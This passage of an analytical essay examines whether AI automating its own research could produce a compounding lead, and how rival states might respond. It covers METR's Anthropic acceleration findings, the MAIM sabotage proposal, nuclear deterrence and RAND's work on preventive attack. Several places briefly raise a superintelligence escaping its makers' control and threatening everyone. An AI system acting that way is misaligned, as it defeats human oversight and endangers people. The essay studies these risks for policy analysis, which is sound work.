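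Analysts at Epoch AI have used the same kind of formula to argue that a shortage of computing power could stop the loop. But the ceiling can be high even if the elasticity is low. In the first row of the table, the ceiling is 2 because labour and computing power have equal weight. If a shortage of good researchers is the main limit on a company today, and labour deserves nine tenths of the weight, the ceiling is 10. Computing power at the leading companies has grown much faster than their staff, so labour may well be the scarcer input. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments.

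Eth and Davidson discuss a second obstacle, the months it takes to train each new model. They think both obstacles would slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent it, and that companies could find ways around them. Long training runs would also help a laggard by limiting how many generations behind it is. If each generation takes three months, a laggard six months behind is two generations behind, and remains so until training gets faster.

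A tight limit on computing power would make chips more important, and models less important, to the balance between states. The leader could no longer pull away just by having better AI researchers, but it would still pull away if it also had more chips. Both governments can count chips more easily than they can judge an unreleased model.

### Whether a whole country could pull away

Davidson applied the same mathematics to national economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The relative sizes of economies have long changed slowly, because most economies have grown at broadly steady percentage rates. Once AI and robots can do all work, output can be spent on more AI and robot labour, which produces more output, so growth could keep speeding up. Davidson's equation is the one above with β = 1, so an economy that starts larger grows faster and can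 eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

Trade changes who counts as the leader, because countries that trade freely with each other behave like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the rest of the world traded freely within itself, its economy would be three times as large, and in the equation it would reach the explosion in a third of the time. To outgrow everyone else combined, the United States would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks it could plausibly reach that share if it leads in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar increase would put the United States at about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

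Breaking off trade would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines it might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Even then, a country that had more than half of world output before the break would have more than half after it, and if economies were doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology spreads. To earn the most from its AI, an American company would sell its services abroad. It might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots with their existing machines, and those robots could then build more robots in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and Chinese companies might take their customers. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest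 only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, most likely by extending the existing controls on AI chips.

A leader can partly choose whether its lead compounds. Selling widely gives its rivals some reason to expect that they will keep up, while tightening controls makes the lead more durable but also gives the laggard evidence that it is the declining side.

### Speed-ups inside one company

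The best direct evidence on the loop comes from Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff working inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

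*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

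Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. That is a sensible reason for a company that wants to keep its lead, but the removal means that a foreign government has to judge the loop from a summary.

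Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasoned as follows:

1. Capability depends on both software and computing power. If AI speeds up only the software, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
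2. Software research depends on both labour and experiments. If they are equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the speed-up in labour is probably about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve times. The agreement is weak support, because such surveys are unreliable. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey's small sample and wording, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

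Cotra's reasoning supports both sides of the argument about β. Ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, and because ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to improve continually just to hold progress at the doubled rate. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that AI is improving and that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from speeding up further.

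Cotra and Mowshowitz mention a naive extrapolation in which the explosion arrives within about a year. The growth equation gives nearly the same answer. For any positive β, percentage growth is inversely proportional to the time left before T, so if growth has become 1.9 times as fast in one year, T is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, years away. This estimate assumes that each point on the index is a fixed percentage gain in capability. It is also very sensitive to the measured acceleration. T is ten years away with METR's lowest figure of 1.1, two and a half years away with 1.4, and about six months away with 2.9.

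The extrapolation also assumes that the acceleration will continue, which a single doubling cannot show. A similar jump came when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. The best scores on Epoch AI's index have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. The new technique raised the rate of progress once, and progress then continued in a straight line. Better evidence for a positive β would be a second doubling that took less time than the first, with no new technique or surge in computing power to explain it.

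METR's findings may describe the early part of such a process. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's policy defines this acceleration as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automated research as a plausible cause. Based on METR's assessment, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the acceleration threshold.

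### Better methods or more chips

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a further reason to take the software loop seriously when he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had usually been too high. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits the view that a shortage of chips would hurt experiments more than the final training run.

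If most progress comes from ideas, a leader gains more from having better AI researchers. But ideas are easier to copy than chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that a developer with fairly modest computing power could build dangerous models once it had the right methods. Another commenter replied that Kaplan's statement covered only most of the models, and that the strongest had probably used more computing power.

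Kaplan's correction also affects the estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. That estimate relies on outsiders' figures for how much computing power each model took. If those figures are too high for the leading models, later models saved less computing power than they seemed to, and a follower with few chips will take longer to catch up than the estimate suggests.

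Anthropic has begun to publish some of the relevant numbers in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. If several companies reported these figures every few months, outsiders could see whether research speeds up as AI takes over more of it.

### What the laggard has to believe

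In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil said they differ mainly in how far they believe in a software-only explosion, in which AI uses a fixed stock of chips so much better that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to expect that, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will do all AI research in 2027.

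Opinion had been moving towards Kokotajlo's view that month. Two weeks earlier, Patel had written in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Progress in fields where a computer can check the answers, along with METR's findings, had changed Patel's mind.

The side that is behind can fear an intelligence explosion without being sure one will happen. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a small lead might compound into a much larger one, and that rivals who believed this could take extreme preventive action even if such compounding turned out to be technically impossible. They also note that rivals may expect to catch up eventually, which would make a period of weakness easier to accept.

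In the small model, whether the laggard attacks can depend on how likely it thinks an explosion is. Suppose its share is 0.40 today, and it expects that share to fall to 0.14 in the next period if an explosion comes and to stay the same otherwise. War now is worth 0.30 to it. The best available peace is worth 0.37 if an explosion is certain not to happen and 0.14 if one is certain. The laggard therefore attacks if it puts the chance of an explosion above about 30 per cent. At Erdil's 20 per cent, peace is worth 0.32 and it waits. At 50 per cent, peace is worth 0.25 and it attacks. If the laggard expected to recover later, it would tolerate a higher chance, because fewer of its future periods would be bad.

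## The proposal that rivals sabotage a runaway AI project

A laggard that fears an intelligence explosion could try to prevent one by disabling the leader's AI project rather than starting a war. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, predicted this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and call the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

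The proposal assumes that an AI lead compounds, so the laggard cannot rely on the leader's promises about how it will use a superintelligence that does not exist yet.

### How the threat is supposed to work

The argument has five steps:

1. A state hands its AI research over to AI systems that work without people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this an intelligence recursion.
2. A lead of a few months grows into a superintelligence that no other state has.
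3. If the state controls its superintelligence, it can dominate its rivals. If it loses control, the superintelligence threatens everyone.
4. The rivals expect to lose either way, so they disable the project while they still can.
5. The leader foresees this and does not attempt a recursion.

The fourth step contains the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) wrote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The danger of losing control gives rivals another motive, which the small model leaves out, because even a leader that meant to keep its promises might build something it could not restrain.

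MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states will behave this way by default, and that states can make the standoff safer by planning for it. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, start with mild measures, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed. They hope this will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can verify what each other is doing.

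Under MAIM, states act before a rival's project is complete, whereas mutual assured destruction threatens punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, but most of it is closer to a preventive attack, since the leader need not be about to attack. The RAND analyst Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War superpowers avoided direct war because neither could gain by striking first, and MAIM would make striking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

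A nuclear attack is also easy to recognise, and Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists this clear red line among the reasons nuclear deterrence succeeds. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the proposal falls short of the usual conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear reply, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

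That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country can see that its power grid has failed but may not know how a foreign company does its research. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it. By October 2026 AI had probably helped make Anthropic's progress about twice as fast, but people still directed the research. Nobody could easily have named the day such a company crossed into a recursion.

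### What sabotage would gain

Sabotage delays a shift in power but does not settle the dispute. A variant of the small model shows how much the delay is worth. As in the earlier example of a laggard that chooses whether to arm, the two sides share the gains from peace equally, and δ is 0.9. They divide the benefits 70–30 now and 90–10 once the leader has superintelligence, which takes one period to build. The figures exclude the costs of sabotage and any retaliation.

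| Outcome | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| The leader holds back | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The leader races and nobody stops it | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Sabotage delays the leader by one period | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Sabotage delays the leader by five periods | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The leader does better by racing than by holding back, even if sabotage delays it by five periods. The threat deters it only if it stands to lose more than about a tenth of everything at stake from the damage and the risk of war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, made the same point without a model. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals wreck it, so it might as well try. In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja defend a more modest aim than preventing superintelligence. They say threats could still push the leader towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection.

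The laggard gains less than 0.02 from a one-period delay, which would not justify much risk. Sabotage therefore makes sense mainly if the laggard can repeat it or use the time to catch up.

### Delaney's three premises

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy tried to estimate how likely all this is. Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China is considering sabotage, and gives each premise a probability given that the earlier ones hold.

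| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% | 70% |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | About 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | 25% |

The figures also imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. That outcome could lead to a major war, so the 25 per cent figure is not reassuring on its own.

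The case for the first premise rests on an intelligence explosion. China cares about the gap in capability, since getting superintelligence a week early would not give the United States dominance. But a small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research, and Delaney expects this to take months or years, long enough for Chinese intelligence agencies to notice. The best argument against the premise is that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so China's leaders might not see the danger in time.

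There is still little evidence about Chinese opinion. Early in 2026, Mazarr wrote that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw AI as a gradual competition and expected no moment of profound disadvantage. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security has since written that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That is a fear of particular attacks, and a government can fear those without expecting to lose its place as a great power.

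The second premise rests on distrust. The United States has overthrown governments that it saw as threats to its interests, and Delaney finds it hard to imagine an American promise that would still bind once no other country could enforce it. But the United States might not want to use its power against China. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would make an American victory almost certain, from an overwhelming one, which would let the United States win while losing almost nothing. With only a decisive advantage, the United States might decide that a confrontation was not worth the lost trade, the diverted resources or the remaining risk to its cities.

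Fear of American retaliation is one reason for China to hold back. In the small model, higher losses from war were enough to stop a declining laggard from attacking. Another reason is confidence in catching up. A laggard that expects to stay close behind, through its own research or by stealing the leader's models, doesn't expect to lose much power and so has no reason to strike.

Peace may hold even if the laggard falls far behind for a while. Suppose its share drops from 0.3 to 0.1, stays there for several periods and then returns to 0.3. War now is worth 0.2 to it. If the weak spell lasts five periods, the best available peace is worth 0.206, so the laggard waits. If the spell lasts six, peace is worth 0.196, so the laggard attacks. This assumes that the leader allows the recovery, which a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent. To wait, the laggard must therefore also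 trust the leader not to block its recovery while far ahead.

China's shortage of chips weakens this reason for restraint, even if its models are as good as American ones. Russia has still less hope of catching up. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article that introduced MAIM to a wider public, says Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting the technology first. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a state might prefer war if it could neither disrupt the leader's project nor steal its models. A state further behind may therefore be more dangerous than the one in second place.

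In support of the third premise, Delaney argues that American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. The United States could also get most of what it wants from an agreement that leaves both countries intact, particularly if China agreed to slow down too. However, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might think it was bluffing. They could also protect their projects better and carry on.

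Delaney's product is easier to calculate than to interpret, because each government's choice depends on what it expects of the other. If China expects the United States to fight back, it is less likely to attack. If the United States expects to be attacked and to yield, it has little reason to race openly. Deterrence would then have worked perfectly, but the second premise would be false because no attack would have occurred.

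The 25 per cent figure also does not measure whether MAIM is desirable. Delaney notes that people who mainly fear nuclear war will want to avoid sabotage, while those who think nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get that pause.

### What nuclear weapons protect

Whether the laggard faces disempowerment depends largely on its *secure second strike*, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and destroy the attacker's cities in reply. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* therefore defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable every rival's nuclear forces at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

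Fearon, whose work on war supplied the theory of commitment problems, doubts that AI will give any state this ability. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses "AGI" broadly, to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence. He argues that it is more useful to ask what even a superintelligence would find hard than to credit AGI with every power that physics allows. A superintelligence could not, for instance, predict which way an army will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. If AGI is assumed to have every physically possible power, one can imagine threats that no defence could meet, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere.

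Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear weapons let even a much weaker state destroy them without winning a battle. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea, 7 per cent of that of the United States and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny. A determined great power could once have overrun it unless another great power protected it, but its nuclear weapons now make an invasion extremely dangerous. The United States has a vastly larger arsenal but has not been able to make the Kim government give up its nuclear programme.

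If AI multiplied American output many times over, the United States would be even further ahead of North Korea in wealth and conventional weapons, but North Korea could still threaten American cities with nuclear weapons. Fearon concludes that economic growth from AGI would not give a state a meaningful military advantage over a nuclear rival, at least in taking territory. The example isn't perfect because, as Fearon notes, Seoul is so close to the border that North Korea could also devastate it with conventional weapons.

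Fearon compares wars between non-nuclear states to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake, and a government fighting for its survival will usually care more than a foreign power that would like to replace it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on matters Russian leaders consider vital.

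To escape this situation, the leader would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a single surprise attack or build an almost perfect defence. In a surprise attack, thousands of uncertain steps would all have to succeed against an enemy trying to hide its forces and deceive the attacker. The leader would get only one attempt and could not rehearse it under real conditions, so nobody could reliably estimate its chance of success. AI could not master such an attack the way it can master chess, by playing millions of games and learning from the results.

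A hypothetical calculation shows how demanding this is. If a thousand independent steps must all succeed, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance, the whole operation succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. Raising each step's chance to 99.99 per cent raises the overall chance to 90 per cent, which still leaves a one in ten chance that the victim can retaliate. The attacker would also have to believe those figures. Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, asked in the same 80,000 Hours interview whether a president would trust an AI system's report that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon.

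A perfect defence against missiles would not be enough either, because states can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia has worked on a long-range nuclear torpedo, and Fearon thinks it did so partly because of American missile defences and the US withdrawal from the treaty limiting them. A laggard that saw its missiles becoming useless would have a strong incentive to look for alternatives, and would not need AGI to find them.

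Fearon's argument changes the result of the small model. In that model, a laggard whose share falls from 0.3 to 0.1 attacks. If nuclear weapons instead keep its later share at 0.25, p − δp′ is 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.075, which is below the threshold of 0.11. War now is worth 0.2 to the laggard and the best available peace is worth 0.235, so the deal holds. Any later share above about 0.21 is enough. The leader may be thousands of times more capable by then, but that affects the result only through how much it can make the laggard give up.

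### Pressure that stops short of conquest

A laggard that is safe from invasion could still keep less than 0.25 of what is in dispute. Fearon accepts that better targeting could in some cases help the first state that has it to seize territory, for example by disabling American forces at the start of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Nuclear weapons protect most of what is at stake if that is mainly survival and home territory, but in a contest over influence, trade and disputed islands, a laggard could keep its government and lose nearly everything else.

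The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how this might happen. The leader makes a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, and uses its growing strength to enforce them. It may also damage the laggard's economy in ways that are hard to prove. The essay compares this to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which came after a costly arms race and without a military defeat.

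In the small model, such a strategy can succeed without provoking a war. If the laggard's share falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in ten steps of 0.02, p − δp′ is 0.048 at the first step and smaller at each later one. These values are all well below the threshold of 0.11, so the laggard gives way every time. The same fall in one step would make the laggard attack. A patient leader might therefore gain most of what a sudden bid for dominance could have won, at less risk.

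The leading state does not know which demand will go too far. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that this can depend on domestic politics or a political leader's personal honour. Winter-Levy likewise told 80,000 Hours that there is a limit to what anyone can demand of a nuclear state. The limit protects the laggard's core interests, but uncertainty about where it lies could itself cause war.

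### Whether deterrence would survive

Another reply, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), accepts Fearon's account of the past but questions whether it will last. Pimpale argues that disarming a nuclear rival has always been physically possible but has failed as a strategy because it costs too much. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million. One side can always build more missiles than the other can afford to stop. If AI did most of the leader's engineering, the leader's interceptors might cost only $100,000 each, while the laggard still paid $1 million per missile and could no longer keep up.

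The $100,000 interceptor in this example would require a hundredfold fall in price. Pimpale expects AI to make military equipment about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would lower the price of an interceptor only to that of a missile. Pimpale also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Larger savings would have to come from manufacturing and components, where Pimpale expects some, or from robots. A defence may also need far more than one interceptor for each missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors stationed in space.

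Speed matters at least as much as cost, because the laggard can add weapons, hide them better and find new ways to deliver them if it has time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a nuclear arsenal mainly buys time to develop AI. It predicts that China, which has its own AI industry, would keep its deterrent, while Russia might hold out militarily but still decline until its political system failed. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overpower. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, whose views are generally closer to Fearon's, told 80,000 Hours that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion, because the usual countermeasures would come too late.

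Fearon concedes only that if AGI weakened states' current second-strike arrangements, they would race to restore their ability to retaliate, and that this race would bring its own dangers. Fearon thinks a planned attack in such a period is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. The Cold War offers some evidence that a planned attack is unlikely. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, according to the 80,000 Hours interview, and the United States never tried to exploit this with a first strike.

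Pimpale notes that the laggard could respond by enlarging its arsenal, negotiating, or trying to close or disrupt the leader's advantage in AI. A larger arsenal becomes a losing investment if the leader can neutralise each new weapon for less than it cost, and a leader has little reason to sign a treaty that would benefit only its rival. Interfering with the leader's AI works only if it is done early, so a laggard that accepts this reasoning has a motive for sabotage well before anyone could disarm it.

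### Fear that turns out to be wrong

A lagging state acts on what it believes, and it may wrongly believe that its deterrent is failing. Karl Mueller makes this point in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and Miles Brundage warns there that a state in that position might feel compelled to strike first.

The small model can show how strong the belief has to be for the laggard to attack. Suppose the laggard thinks the leader's AI will defeat the laggard's nuclear forces with probability q, leaving the laggard with 0.1. Otherwise those forces will protect the laggard, and it will keep 0.25. The best available peace is then worth 0.235 − 0.135q to the laggard, and war now is still worth 0.2, so it attacks if q is above about 26 per cent.

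Fearon points out that such attacks can't be tested, which gives only partial protection against this. A leader would want to be nearly certain of success before trying to disarm a nuclear rival, and it could probably never be that certain. But a suspicion of about one in four is enough for the laggard to prefer attacking the leader first. The uncertainty that restrains the leader can therefore alarm the laggard, and neither side can run a test to resolve it.

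Attacking would also be riskier for the laggard than the model assumes, since the leader has nuclear weapons too. If the cost of war is 0.2 instead of 0.1, war now is worth only 0.1, and the laggard accepts peace whatever it believes about q. Limited sabotage is then the more tempting choice, if the laggard thinks it can avoid a full war. According to Pimpale, states that fear losing their deterrent might also allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching their missiles as soon as they detect an attack, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

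### Why the case for racing defeats itself

A few months before Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their proposal, Katzke and Futerman (2024) made a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, addressed to the state leading the race. Supporters of an American race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, and conclude that if they are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

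If superintelligence really would put China at American mercy, Chinese leaders have good reason to risk a limited war to prevent it. The United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing, and the United States has no need to race against them.
- The United States can keep the project secret. That is unlikely for something that needs so much equipment, electricity and staff.
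- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning the race. They will then wait, but the race has to be close, and the United States has no spare time to make its system safe.

The third condition concerns the laggard's confidence in catching up, but from the leader's point of view. A leader can reduce the danger of an attack by staying only slightly ahead, but it then gives up the advantage it was racing for. Espionage creates a similar problem. If China can steal the results, the race does not produce a lasting lead, but if it cannot steal them, China has more reason to attack.

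Katzke and Futerman describe two more dangers, which would remain even if nobody attacked. A system able to defeat every foreign army could kill its makers if they lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed to gain such an advantage would leave them little time to learn how to control the system. If they did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its rivals. An American victory might therefore end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

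Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The payoffs in their example are:

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. The numbers are only illustrative, and this threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the threshold would rise to one half. If it were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and the state would race even if it were sure that its rival would hold back. A state would value racing alone that highly if it was sure that it could control superintelligence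 and that nobody would attack it first.

The example also gives both sides the same payoffs. But if a lead compounds, the leader is more likely to win and may value racing more, so the laggard could want mutual restraint while the leader does not. The threat of sabotage might correct this by making it less attractive for the leader to race alone.

Even a leader that takes the danger seriously may go ahead. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. The government regards these outcomes as equally disastrous, so it builds the system. It would prefer restraint only if it believed that the chance of China going ahead was below 10 per cent.

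## RAND's comparison of attacks to prevent and to keep an AI monopoly

Supporters of sabotage expect the laggard to attack before the leader's project succeeds, but a leader could also attack after succeeding, to stop its rivals from catching up. Burdette and Demelash (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, compared these two kinds of attack in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They use "AGI" for AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

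A state that attacks to prevent a monopoly is falling further behind, while one that attacks to keep a monopoly is losing its lead. The finding therefore implies that a shrinking lead is more dangerous than a growing one, at least once AGI exists.

The abstract of the first version compares preventive wars. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares preventive attacks, which can include sabotage that never leads to war. Both versions describe only war as unlikely in absolute terms, so the study is less reassuring about sabotage.

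### Four variables

The study's framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes in full:

1. What kind of shift in power a state expects.
2. How well the available forms of preventive attack would work.
3. How much they would cost.
4. How inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. This can mean a war, or excessive demands that the rival makes once it is stronger.

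The fourth variable includes Fearon's idea that a declining side fears the later peace as well as a later war. The small model represents the first variable as the fall from p to p′ and the third as the cost k. It leaves out the second by assuming that a war settles everything permanently.

According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if political leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they expect the change to come quickly and the first state's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states that are behind will think they have time to catch up, so an attack is less likely.

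Karl Mueller, another RAND analyst, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that enthusiasts think AGI could give a state offensive weapons that nobody could stop, a defence against nuclear attack, explosive growth, or the ability to manipulate its rivals' politics. A government that expected all four would fear a much larger shift than one that expected only faster growth.

In the study's worst case, a government expects AGI to leave it permanently at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy it. It might then attack if it believed that force would prevent this without starting a general war that would destroy it anyway. The government would have to hold all of these beliefs at once, which helps explain why the overall probability is low.

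Patell and Guest make a similar point about a laggard facing the United States. The laggard may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that the United States would use it to threaten the laggard's survival. If the laggard thought the first claim was 80 per cent likely to be true, and each later claim 80 per cent likely if the ones before it were true, it would see only a 51 per cent chance that all three were true.

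### Why a monopoly is worth defending

The small model suggests why the holder of a monopoly would be more willing to fight. Suppose, as in the sabotage example, that the two sides share the gains from peace equally and divide the benefits 70–30 today. AGI would change that division to 90–10, and if the laggard then caught up, it would become 50–50. As before, δ is 0.9 and the rising side can offer everything at stake in the present period.

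The table compares a laggard about to face the monopoly with a leader about to lose it. The second and third rows assume that an attack causes losses equal to a tenth of the total.

| Condition for attacking | Laggard falling from 0.3 to 0.1 | Leader falling from 0.9 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| War costs it less than | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| The attack delays the shift by at least | 29 periods | 5 periods |
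| The chance of the shift is above | 94% | 31% |

The leader will accept a war about three times as costly, even for a much shorter delay and on much weaker evidence. If the shift is certain but the stronger side might leave the old division alone, the percentages in the last row also apply to the fourth variable, where they give the chance that the stronger side will demand more.

Most of the difference arises because the leader stands to lose 0.4 and the laggard only 0.2. If the leader expected to fall only to 0.7, it would attack if war cost less than 0.17, which is much closer to the laggard's limit. The rest of the difference arises because, as before, concessions today mean less to a side that already gets most of the benefits.

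The leader also has the stronger incentive to attack in the original model, where the rising side dictates the later terms. In that model, the laggard attacks if war costs it less than 0.2, and the leader attacks if war costs it less than 0.8. The laggard attacks only if the chance of the shift exceeds 44 per cent, while the leader's threshold is about 6 per cent. With Patell and Guest's three beliefs at 80 per cent each, the laggard would attack in this harsher version but wait in the other.

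The leader may also find an attack easier than a laggard would. Mueller notes that the American AI industry is large and varied, so crippling it with missiles or bombs would take more than a few small strikes. A monopolist attacking a smaller programme would have fewer targets to hit, and could use its own AI to find them. It would also know what AGI can do, whereas a laggard attacking before AGI exists would have to rely on forecasts.

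RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that doubt about what AGI will do could make the pressure to attack especially strong, or could discourage governments from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. In the model, doubt restrains the laggard more than the leader because the laggard needs to be more certain before it attacks.

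These results depend on how badly the laggard expects to do. If it thinks the monopoly will leave it with nothing instead of a tenth of the benefits, it attacks if war costs less than 0.2, and the chance it assigns to the shift need only exceed 63 per cent. A government that expects to be overthrown may value its survival more than any share of the benefits, which would lower the 63 per cent threshold further.

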